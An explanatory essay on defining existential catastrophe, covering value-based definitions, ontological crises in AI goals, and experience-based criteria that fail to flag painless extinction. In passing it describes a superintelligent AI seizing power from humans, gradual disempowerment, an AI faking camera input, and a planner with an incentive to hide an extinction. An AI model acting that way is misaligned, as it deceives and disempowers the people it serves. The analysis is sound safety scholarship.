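# Defining existential catastrophe by what humans would experience

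## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and where a definition can look

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the concept to separate such events from disasters that humanity could outlive. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would be horrible but would not qualify, because people could eventually recover. Writers on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence have since adopted the concept. Most of their definitions are based on the disappearance of humanity or on a loss of value. Under a less familiar kind of definition, a future is catastrophic if the humans in it would experience it, or report it, as terrible.

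Two definitions dominate the literature. Bostrom (2013), as quoted in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this. His definition covers extinction without naming it because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He sorts the possible outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

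In these definitions, "humanity" includes more than the biological species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* cites Ord, who includes any new moral agents that humans might give rise to, and Bostrom, who sees no reason to think that the species concept matches what people have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that alone would not be a catastrophe.

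### Extinction, value and potential

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys ways to define the idea precisely. The simplest is to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. The definition has to specify *premature* extinction, since the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does, and it has to cover intelligent and sentient successors as well as *Homo sapiens*. Even with these changes, it leaves out too much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of rebellion, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, although the regime had already done most of the damage. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which a superintelligent AI takes all power from humans, creates a future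 of almost no value, and conserves the human species much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

Greaves therefore turns to loss of value. One option is to define an existential catastrophe after the fact, as anything that ends up causing the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened, since even a very secure dictatorship might fall. Trivial acts could also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road changes which people are later born, through a long, unforeseeable chain of events, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny.

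Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Greaves gives this a formal statement. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is the value of a future, and p is the probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted for C and for immediate, painless extinction, respectively. The left side is the expected value that C destroys, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves deliberately leaves the fraction α vague, suggesting 90% but also considering 50% reasonable.

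Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the future as it now stands is worth 100. A dictatorship then takes over, and it has a 99% chance of lasting as long as humanity does. The future is worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if it falls. Expected value drops to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, a loss of about 94, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even at the stricter threshold.

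It is not obvious how to adjust the probabilities for C. In a case that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship owns AI technology that makes its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else leads a grim life and reasonably hopes for liberation. If they discovered the truth, their expectations would collapse, and simply updating on the discovery would make the discovery itself count as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong to Greaves, because the harm came with the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. She instead uses counterfactual imaging, which shifts the probability of each world in which the event does not happen to the worlds that would have resulted had it happened. Discovering a lock-in does not cause one, so imaging on the discovery leaves the probability of lock-in unchanged. Tracking how an observer's own probabilities change over time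 would not solve the problem, because the observer would be dead after an extinction and could not register it.

The remaining candidate is potential, the term Bostrom and Ord use. If potential means the best future that remains possible, it hardly ever falls. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse leaves the best future possible. Strictly speaking, so does extinction, since there is a tiny chance that a quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity. Avoiding this result requires weighting futures by their probability, and Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value. Her preferred definition requires the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that, much of the time, all of these definitions pick out the same events.

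### Definitions with and without value words

"Value" and "desirable" are evaluative words, so two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is desirable. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. The only existing one she knows of defines existential catastrophe as extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might have two advantages. It would make existential catastrophe easier to discuss in scientific settings, which often discourage explicit talk of value. It would also let people with different values agree on which events are existential catastrophes and dispute only how bad those events are. Greaves is not persuaded by either point. Scientists could study particular scenarios descriptively even if the general concept is evaluative, and she doesn't see why agreeing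 on the list of events is more useful than agreeing on how bad they are.

In practice authors mix description with value judgement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example of catastrophic harm, but defines existential risk in terms of humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, get further by separating extinction from permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared, which is fully descriptive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost "meaningful influence" over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, and deciding what counts as "meaningful" requires a value judgement. The word is hard to avoid because people could be disempowered and still survive and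 prosper materially. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one route to this outcome that would not show up in a count of deaths, in which machines outcompete people at work, at making decisions and even at companionship, until the feedback that used to keep society responsive to human needs breaks down.

Greaves does see a use for a partly descriptive definition, which replaces some of the value words with descriptive ones that, in the author's opinion, pick out the cases that matter in the actual world. Such a definition is sharper and narrower, and it reflects its author's opinions.

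### A rule that a machine could apply

People can work with a phrase such as "a large fraction of the value" because they can argue over each hard case as it comes up, but a machine may have to apply a definition without that argument. Suppose that someone asks an advanced AI to prevent existential catastrophes. It could generate possible plans, predict the future to which each leads, and discard every plan whose future is unacceptable. The last step needs a *criterion*, a rule that takes a description of a possible future and determines whether it counts as a catastrophe. The word "desirable" will not appear in a predictive model's output, so somebody has to supply a rule that works on what does appear there. The procedure cannot run without a descriptive definition, which is a better reason for wanting one than the two that Greaves considers.

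Developers of present-day AI systems mostly take a different approach. In its guidelines for its model Claude, the AI company Anthropic asks the model to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it affects, and then to make a judgement call. Anthropic also sets a few hard constraints that no instruction can lift. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company added a requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity. Such a rule depends on the model's grasp of ordinary language, which may well be enough for familiar cases. It is less clear what "disempower" would refer to in a future very unlike anything people have used the word to describe.

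A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out differences in value between futures on the same side of the line, however well someone draws it. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to nothing but make civilisation 5% worse at all later times. A planner that sought only to minimise catastrophe would choose the government, even though it keeps only 95% of the value of a surviving civilisation and running the risk keeps 99% on average. Bostrom thought the concept most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Even if they do, the criterion must still classify each future correctly.

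### From physical facts to reports

Greaves faces a version of the remaining problem when she considers basing her definition on objective chances. Chemistry, biology, psychology and social science all describe the same world at different levels, and she asks which level the definition should use and what would justify that choice. She prefers probabilities based on evidence partly because this question has no easy answer. Anyone writing a criterion still faces the question, because the criterion has to take its input from some level.

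Physical facts cause experiences, experiences contribute to beliefs and judgements, and these lead people to say things. A criterion about human lives can use any link in this causal chain. A *physical criterion* uses physical or biological facts, such as the number of living human bodies. An *experience-based criterion* depends only on what the humans in a future experience, and a *report-based criterion* depends only on what they say or signal about their lives. A criterion could also use their beliefs.

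If an earthquake strikes a city, the physical record lists the collapsed apartment blocks, the broken water main and the dead. That record can be accurate in every physical detail and still omit fear and thirst, unless someone adds a theory that relates brain states to feelings.

A description of the earthquake at the level of experience includes a man who is cold and in pain under a fallen beam, and a girl three streets away who wakes, feels her bed shake and goes back to sleep. The list of buildings left out these experiences. But the new description leaves out the crack in the school's foundations, because nobody has noticed it, and it stops including people once they die.

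People's beliefs cover more than what they feel at present, but they can be wrong. A woman abroad, who felt no tremor, believes her brother is dead when he is digging out his neighbours. The trapped man believes help is close, and he may also be wrong. *Secret lock-in* is the same situation across a whole civilisation, where almost everyone has reasonable, hopeful beliefs about the future even though there is nothing to hope for.

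The last option is to define existential catastrophe by people's reports, such as emergency calls, text messages, and the forms survivors fill in a month later. Outsiders can observe these directly, unlike feelings or beliefs. But reports can be missing or false, because unconscious people can't make them and a father may tell his children that everything is fine when it isn't.

Each step along the chain makes a criterion less dependent on the vocabulary of physics, which is useful if a later theory might describe the world in entirely different terms (an *ontology shift*). But each step also adds a place where the connection to the original facts can fail, because different causes can have the same effect.

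Two futures are *indistinguishable* for a criterion if they are the same in everything it depends on. The criterion must then give the same result for both, however else they differ. Suppose the earthquake survivors all write "no complaints" on their forms. In one future they really have none. In another they are hungry, and a clerk has warned them that complaints will delay the food. A criterion that depends only on the forms gives the same result for both futures. One that counts only bodies and buildings gives the same result whether or not a city's injured have painkillers.

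Two futures can also differ even though every human experience is the same in both. Suppose the city museum kept a famous painting and a perfect copy in the same store, and the earthquake crushed one of them. The staff believe the survivor is the original and hang it on the wall. They are right in one future and wrong in the other, but nobody ever finds out. Whether this is a defect in an experience-based criterion depends on whether anything of value was lost with the original, and someone who holds that only experience matters will say nothing was. An indistinguishable pair becomes a loophole when one of its futures is a catastrophe and the other is not.

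## Why physical definitions can break, and why experience looks more stable

A physical definition refers to things in a particular model of the world, such as bodies, cells or atoms. When scientists or machines replace that model with a better one, the new model may contain nothing recognisable as these things, and the definition can then no longer be applied. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and proposed a method for resolving it.

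In his framework, an agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of its environment, and its goal is a function that assigns a number, the utility, to each state of that model. One of his examples is an agent whose model uses only classical physics and which has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers can define this goal in terms of moving atoms, since the motion of atoms determines temperature. Then the agent adopts quantum mechanics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the goal function assigns no utility to any of the new states. The agent cannot plan until a person or a procedure extends the function to those states. A criterion for existential catastrophe has the same problem, since it is a goal function with only two values.

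Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that collects spare change around the house. The robot's model of the world consists of everyday objects until a prankster replaces it with a model based on particle physics. The program then crashes because its goal function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't provide. A procedure that supplied a new goal automatically could supply the wrong one without any error message, which would be harder to notice than a crash.

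### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc demonstrates his method on a corridor. An agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and stays put if it steps into a wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares, and its goal is undefined on all of them.

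The method is to find a map φ from the new states to the old ones. For each of the five new squares, φ gives a probability for each of the four old squares. If U is the old utility function, the value of a new square is the average of U over the old squares, weighted by those probabilities. This new utility function is written U∘φ.

Countless maps would produce some answer, so de Blanc lists what a good one requires. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should match each state with its twin, and if they are nearly identical, φ should nearly do so. To turn this into numbers, he adds a second map, ψ, from the old states back to the new. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict a step in the five-square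 corridor, you can translate the agent's position into the four-square model with φ, take the step there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the five-square model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. On this description, the search chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

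Here Tˣ is the table of probabilities for where action x takes the agent, and A is the table for what the agent sees in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of each table.

The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. This is the best φ from ten runs:

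| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Intuitively, the right end of the new corridor maps to the right end of the old one, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right end. De Blanc allows that the agent might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

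The middle square has no counterpart among the old squares, and φ splits it almost evenly between two of them. Suppose that instead of a goal, the agent had a criterion that counts being in the left half of the corridor as a catastrophe. The translated criterion gives the middle square 0.503, which doesn't classify it as safe or a catastrophe. Rounding makes it a catastrophe. But the corridor is the same from either end, so the mirror image of this map fits the two models equally well, and the agent has no evidence favouring either map. The mirrored map gives the middle square 0.496, which rounds to safe.

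The translation is also imprecise near the middle. An agent that steps right from the middle square always arrives at the fourth. But multiplying out the published tables shows that translating through the four-square model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the search is impractical for large models. Even with better computers, if φ sends two new states to the same old state, the translated criterion must treat them alike, whatever differences the new theory reveals between them. This could happen with any distinction that the old model lacked.

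### Diamonds and living human bodies

The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* uses a goal that looks much easier to define than human survival. An AI with unlimited computing power must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers can apparently just count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

One difficulty, the *unknown substrate*, is that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, protons are made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something undiscovered. A definition of diamond at any of these levels relies on a theory that later physics could replace.

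A separate difficulty, *unknown representation*, would remain even if physics were complete. The AI's model may predict its camera images perfectly while its programmers don't know which part of the model, if any, corresponds to diamonds. They can read the predicted images because they know the format of the camera's output, but they don't know how to read the rest of the model.

Arbital considers an AI whose programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, so the amount of diamond is always well defined. Then its sensors record the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and its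 actions would be hard to predict. A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would keep trying to increase the amount of diamond. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats finding a formula for it as an open problem.

A criterion could count a future as a catastrophe if it contains fewer than some number of living human bodies. Both "living" and "body" would then need definitions, which can be made more detailed by referring to organs, then cells, molecules, atoms and finally quantum fields. The added detail raises cases that the everyday words never had to settle. Once physicists knew about neutrons, for example, they could ask whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, should count as carbon in a diamond. Similar cases for bodies include a body whose heart keeps beating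 on a ventilator after the brain has died, a frozen embryo, and a descendant with a heavily edited genome.

Physics alone can't settle such cases. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but have smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether chimpanzees count. Translating a physical criterion therefore involves the kind of value judgement that the criterion was meant to avoid.

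A definition based on human bodies can also break because we don't know how a machine represents them, even without a revolution in physics. A machine that learned its model from data might predict hospital admissions and food sales very well without any single variable for the number of living people. According to Arbital, this problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics, since a more efficient representation of the same objects is enough to break a definition.

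The result depends on how the rule handles a failure. If it counts zero bodies in every quantum future, it will classify them all as extinctions, and a planner that discards catastrophic futures will discard every plan. If the rule skips futures it cannot interpret, it will exclude no plans.

### Choosing a level of description

An obvious response is to write the criterion at a higher level than fundamental physics. People's own values seem to work this way. Parents, for example, still love their children after learning about quarks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that people can keep their values when their knowledge of the lower levels changes radically, because those values concern things at the level of tables and chairs.

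The coin-collecting robot's goal was also defined in terms of everyday objects, but the robot still crashed because the prankster had removed its everyday model. Dai observes that people avoid this by keeping their old model and consulting physics when they need it. He doubts that this habit would carry over to a future where people have many copies of themselves on strange hardware or merge into group minds without clear boundaries.

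Using objective chances (the probabilities that hold whatever anyone knows) also requires choosing which level of theory they come from, which made Greaves wary of them. The chances in fundamental physics can't be relied on, because if physics at that level is deterministic, the future that actually occurs has had a probability of 1 all along, and no event could lower the expected value of the future. But in some good sense a fair coin still has an even chance of landing heads, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had a real chance of ending in nuclear war, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. These chances belong to higher-level theories, and there are many of those. Greaves thinks the chances could perhaps be kept if one level is privileged, or if existential catastrophe is relative to a level.

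Letting the verdict differ between levels, such as the biological and the sociological, does not help a planner that needs one answer. If ten billion healthy people lived in separate rooms and never met, the species would be thriving by a biological criterion, but there would be no society by a sociological one.

### The case for experience

What people see and feel looks like a better foundation. Scientists adopt a new theory because of things they have observed, so the theory has to account for those observations. In 1971, the philosopher of science Heinz Post proposed a version of this as a general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr’s Correspondence Principle* quotes. An acceptable new theory should explain the old theory's success by "degenerating" into it under the conditions where tests had confirmed the old theory well. General relativity, for instance, gives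 nearly the same answers as Newton for slow objects in weak gravity. According to Hartmann, Post based the rule on theories from three centuries of physics and chemistry, and used it to argue that successive theories are similar enough to compare. Niels Bohr thought it so obvious that quantum theory must recover classical results that he refused to call this a principle.

Post did find one awkward exception to his rule. He held that physicists cannot fully recover classical mechanics from quantum mechanics, but he counted this against quantum mechanics rather than his rule. The philosopher Hans Radder thinks the rule holds there too.

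The argument for experience does not need the old equations to survive, only the observations. Bas van Fraassen calls this weaker requirement empirical adequacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes a definition in which a theory is empirically adequate, or "saves the phenomena", if it is correct about the observable things and events in the world. Van Fraassen's view that science need aim no higher than this has never had many supporters, but those who want more from a theory still want it to be empirically adequate.

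Theories of quantum gravity have the most trouble meeting the requirement, because in many of them space and time are not fundamental. Any measurement seems to involve something at a definite place and time, such as a pointer on a dial. *The philosophy of causal set theory* (2023) explains that a fundamental theory has to make predictions, and that predictions in physics concern things in particular regions of spacetime, so a theory can seemingly be coherent only if spacetime exists. Huggett and Wüthrich (2012), in *Emergent Spacetime and Empirical (In)coherence*, ask whether theories without fundamental spacetime are therefore empirically incoherent, meaning that if they were true, nobody would have good grounds for believing them.

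In *Out of Nowhere* (2021), Huggett and Wüthrich say no general argument shows that a basic physical theory must contain space. They compare the situation to the arrival of atomism. A seventeenth-century critic could have objected that everything we observe is continuous, so the basic theory must contain continuous bodies, but bodies made of atoms can look continuous when the gaps are too small to see. Non-commutative field theory is a more extreme case. Its basic objects are elements of an algebra and it has no points of space, yet physicists can still derive the particle collisions that detectors record. In the theories they survey, a theory may drop space but must recover the detector readings, because observations can't support a theory that implies they are impossible.

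An experience-based criterion is meant to survive changes in physical theory. Learning about quarks, for example, does not change how much a toothache hurts. Physics might stop using cells, atoms or even space as basic concepts, but a theory that left no room for what people observe would have no evidence to support it.

The corridor example also seems to support this. De Blanc notes that the set of possible sensory inputs is one part of an agent's ontology that does not change, and the two ends of his corridor translated cleanly because the agent could see when it was at either one. A commenter on Arbital argues that serious proposals start from perception anyway, and that if an AI learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, it could use the same method to relearn this under a new physical theory.

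### What stays fixed and what does not

De Blanc considers goals that depend only on an agent's inputs and rejects them, because programmers care about changes in the world and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. For example, if programmers asked Arbital's diamond AI for pictures of diamonds, it could build a device that holds pictures up to its own camera. An experience-based criterion avoids this particular problem because it concerns what humans experience, not what the machine receives. But it also loses an advantage of input-based goals, which is that camera signals arrive in a fixed format whatever physics the machine's model uses. A stranger's headache is a hidden feature of the environment, not an input, so the machine has to find it in its model just as it would have to find a diamond.

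A headache therefore presents the same two difficulties as the diamond, because nobody knows what it ultimately consists of or where a learned model would represent it. Dai points out that our everyday models work as if each person carried a label with the amount of pain they feel. A list of particles with their positions and velocities has no such label, so somebody has to decide which patterns of movement count as pain and which patterns count as a person who could be in pain.

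Huggett and Wüthrich briefly consider this question and put it aside. They argue that once a theory yields all the physical events, the only thing left to explain is how mind and body are connected within it, and every theory faces that problem. This is a fair defence of quantum gravity, but it does not help an experience-based criterion, which cannot be applied until someone solves that problem.

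Observations also differ from experiences. Van Fraassen's requirement covers observable things and events, such as a thermometer that reads 20 degrees. A theory could be right about all of them, including every word and grimace of a hospital patient, without describing what the patient feels.

Even complete agreement about observations may not settle how to translate one model's variables into another's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) show when a translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one part from the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever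 variable he uses, if and only if she could also work out hers from either part alone. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either part itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each.

Temperature passes this test. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be measured from any sizeable region, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives no further information about distant regions. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might have kept its goal if its programmers had identified temperature by this pattern rather than by the motion of atoms.

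Pain fits the theorem less well. Suppose the two observable parts are a patient's face and words. Pain helps to explain both, but a stoic patient may show it in neither, so neither part reliably reveals it. A translation may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

The theorem tolerates small failures. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can infer that side with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the side to within about 0.12 bits. The failure would be much larger for a patient who hides pain half the time.

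Concepts may converge more in practice than any theorem guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, and that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts humans can recognise. So an advanced AI may well have a usable concept of pain. But this evidence comes from ordinary cases, and a criterion for existential catastrophe has to work in extraordinary ones. Post's rule has a similar limit, since it protects an old theory only under the conditions in which people have tested it.

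The argument from observation does show that experience is a good check on a translation. If someone proposes a new definition of "living human body", we can apply it to a hospital ward where twenty patients are awake and talking. If nothing there meets the definition, or two hundred things do, the definition is wrong. Similarly, a definition of pain should apply to a patient begging for morphine. De Blanc's method already includes such a check, in the terms that compare what the two models predict the agent will see. Huggett and Wüthrich recommend the same approach in physics, where they take successful predictions as the best guide to which derived structures are physically meaningful.

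The argument leaves open whether experience needs translation. A check can rule out bad translations and still leave several that pass. For example, the corridor map and its mirror image fit the agent's observations equally well but disagree about the middle square. Similarly, two definitions of pain could agree about every patient doctors have examined but disagree about a copy of a human mind running on a computer, and a later theory of experience might revise both. An experience-based criterion has the advantage of many test cases from familiar life, but there are fewest for the futures that least resemble the present.

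## How an experience-based criterion is written, and why painless extinction escapes it

An experience-based criterion takes one line to write down. Let w be a possible future, e(w) the experiences of all the humans in it, and r(w) everything those humans say or signal about their lives. A criterion K is experience-based if

K(w) = f(e(w)),

where f is some function whose only outputs are "catastrophe" and "not a catastrophe". Replacing e(w) with r(w) gives a report-based criterion.

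If e(w) = e(v), then K(w) = K(v), since f receives the same input both times. This is the indistinguishability property in symbols, and it holds for any f. Changing f therefore cannot separate two futures that contain the same experiences. To separate them, we would have to give f more information than e provides. Sen (2011) points out in *Information and invariance in normative choice* that any principle of choice uses some kinds of information and rules out others, and that we can assess a principle by what it rules out.

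Let e(w) record each person's whole sequence of experiences, in order and with dates. If it recorded only the moments and not their order, a life that steadily improves could have the same record as one that steadily gets worse. Even when e(w) includes order and dates, painless extinction is a problem for the criterion.

Ruling out information is sometimes an advantage. Suppose ten billion people fall into a coma and die twenty years later without waking. A criterion that counts living bodies treats those twenty years as survival. An experience-based criterion treats this future the same as one in which everyone died at the start. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and dying after such a coma, which suggests that bodily survival is not what matters.

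### Choosing the function

The formula doesn't specify which experiences are bad or how to combine them. Someone has to choose what to measure, which could be how pleasant each moment feels or how people rate their lives on reflection. These can differ greatly. For example, the parents of a newborn may have miserable nights and still think their lives have never been better.

The rule then has to combine billions of scores into one verdict. It could use the average, the total or the score of the worst-off person. The worst-off person's score is a poor guide, because in any population of ten billion somebody is dying in pain. To avoid classifying every large future as a catastrophe, the threshold would have to be set below that person's score, and then a future in which everybody suffered as badly as the worst-off people do now would not count as a catastrophe either.

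The rule also needs a threshold and a baseline to measure it from, such as a fixed score, the present day, or the future that would otherwise have happened.

Permanence is harder to define. In a case that Greaves calls *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a sadist creates so many tortured people in the 21st century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 life goes on as before. Over the whole future, the loss of value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but counted from 2200 there is no loss. Greaves suggests that a definition could exclude this case by also requiring a loss from every later starting date. An experience-based version would apply f again to the experiences after each date and classify the future as catastrophic only if every result was bad, but after an extinction there are no experiences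 to apply f to.

### Four futures

Here are four invented futures, each of which lasts indefinitely once it begins. Scores run from 0 to 10.

| Future | People | Score of each person | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: humanity flourishes | 10 billion | 7 | 7 | 70 billion |
| B: painless extinction | 0 | none | undefined | 0 |
| C: a few survivors | 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| D: dictatorship | 10 billion | 3 | 3 | 30 billion |

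Most writers on existential risk would want a criterion to flag B, C and D and to spare A.

A rule that flags any average below 4 catches only D. It also ranks C above A, so a planner that tried to raise the average would have a reason to get rid of nearly everyone. For B, the average is zero divided by zero, and a programmer has to decide how the rule handles that. The usual conventions for empty sets would let B pass. Mathematicians often define the minimum of an empty set as infinity, so a rule that judged each future by its worst-off person would rank B as the best possible. In Python, a test of whether every item in a list meets a condition returns "True" for an empty list, so "Everyone alive is content" would be true of B.

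One way to calculate B is to average over everyone who has ever lived. But if that average is 5 so far, painless extinction leaves it at 5 permanently, so the extinction doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the rule.

A rule based on totals does better. If it flags any loss of more than 90% of A's total, it flags B, which loses everything, and C, which keeps about one eight-millionth. It misses D, which loses 57%. Lowering the threshold to 50%, which Greaves also considers reasonable, flags D as well and so classifies all four futures correctly. But the lower threshold also flags a future in which 4.9 billion people, roughly the world population in the mid-1980s, live at 7, even if the population is that small only because couples chose to have fewer children.

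The result for D also depends on where zero is. If a life at 5 is neither better nor worse than no life, and we count from there, A's total is 20 billion and D's is minus 20 billion. D has then lost 200% of A's total, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even under the 90% rule. Any comparison with extinction raises this problem, because someone has to decide where on the scale an empty world belongs.

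A different kind of rule flags a future if some living person judges it catastrophic. Among ten billion people somebody always will, so this rule flags A. Requiring a majority would solve that. In C, the verdict would depend on whether the thousand happy survivors also think about what happened to everyone else. Nobody is alive in B to judge it, so neither version flags it.

### Why nothing in B sets off the alarm

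The failure on B extends to every rule that flags a future only if it contains some experience of a bad kind, such as agony, despair or the thought that all is lost. If everyone in A died in their sleep one night, without warning, the resulting future would be identical to A up to that night and contain no experiences afterwards. Every experience in it would also be in A, so if A has no bad experiences, neither does this future. Any such rule that does not flag A therefore cannot flag painless extinction either.

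The same argument works for complaints, since dead people don't complain. A report-based criterion could instead treat silence as an alarm, just as some trains brake automatically when the driver lets go of a handle. Similarly, an experience-based criterion could require a minimum number of good lives, for example by flagging every future in which fewer than five billion people score 4 or more. This rule gives the right result for all four futures and still depends only on e(w).

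An experience-based criterion can therefore be written to detect extinction, but a rule that does so is hard to justify. The reason for looking at experience was that a catastrophe should be terrible for the people in it. Nobody in C has to feel anything terrible, and the rule flags C because people are missing. The figure of five billion comes from the programmer's opinion about how many people there ought to be.

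A rule that sets a minimum number also gives the same result for futures that seem very different. Suppose humans die out painlessly, and flourishing non-human successors replace them in one future but nothing does in another. Greaves would not necessarily count the first as a catastrophe. But the human experiences are the same in both, so the rule must count both as catastrophes or neither. Widening "human" to include the successors would let the rule distinguish the two futures, although if the successors were digital minds, applying it would first require knowing whether they have experiences.

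### Epicurus and the view that nothing is wrong

One response is to accept that B is not a catastrophe. If nobody suffers, perhaps nothing bad has happened to anyone. Epicurus reasoned this way about the death of a single person in *Letter to Menoeceus*, writing that death is nothing to us because "good and evil imply awareness, and death is the privation of all awareness". He added that we never exist at the same time as our own death.

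The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument as follows. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself. Anything else can be bad for a person only by causing bad experiences, and being dead causes none. So being dead is not bad for the person who has died. If the argument is sound, it applies to ten billion people as well as to one.

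The argument applies to being dead but not to dying, which can hurt. An experience-based criterion can therefore count extinction by plague or famine as an existential catastrophe, but not an extinction in which people die without noticing.

Fear complicates this a little. If people knew that everyone would die painlessly next spring, they would spend the winter in dread, and an experience-based criterion could count that dread. Epicurus thought such fear groundless, because something that causes no trouble when it arrives should not trouble anyone beforehand. Nagel argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is bad, independently of that unhappiness. Someone who agrees with him could likewise say that people dread extinction because they correctly see that it would be bad.

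Whoever is right about the dread, a rule that counts it would classify a painless extinction as an existential catastrophe if people knew about it in advance, but not if it came as a surprise. A planner that had to satisfy the rule would therefore have a perverse incentive to keep the extinction secret.

### Loss without suffering

Epicurus's argument is weak because it assumes that something can be bad for a person only if it causes bad experiences, which ignores the experiences an event prevents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an anaesthetic is good for a surgery patient because it prevents pain, even if it gives him no pleasure. Sedating someone just before a happy occasion is bad for her because she misses it, even if she never feels any pain.

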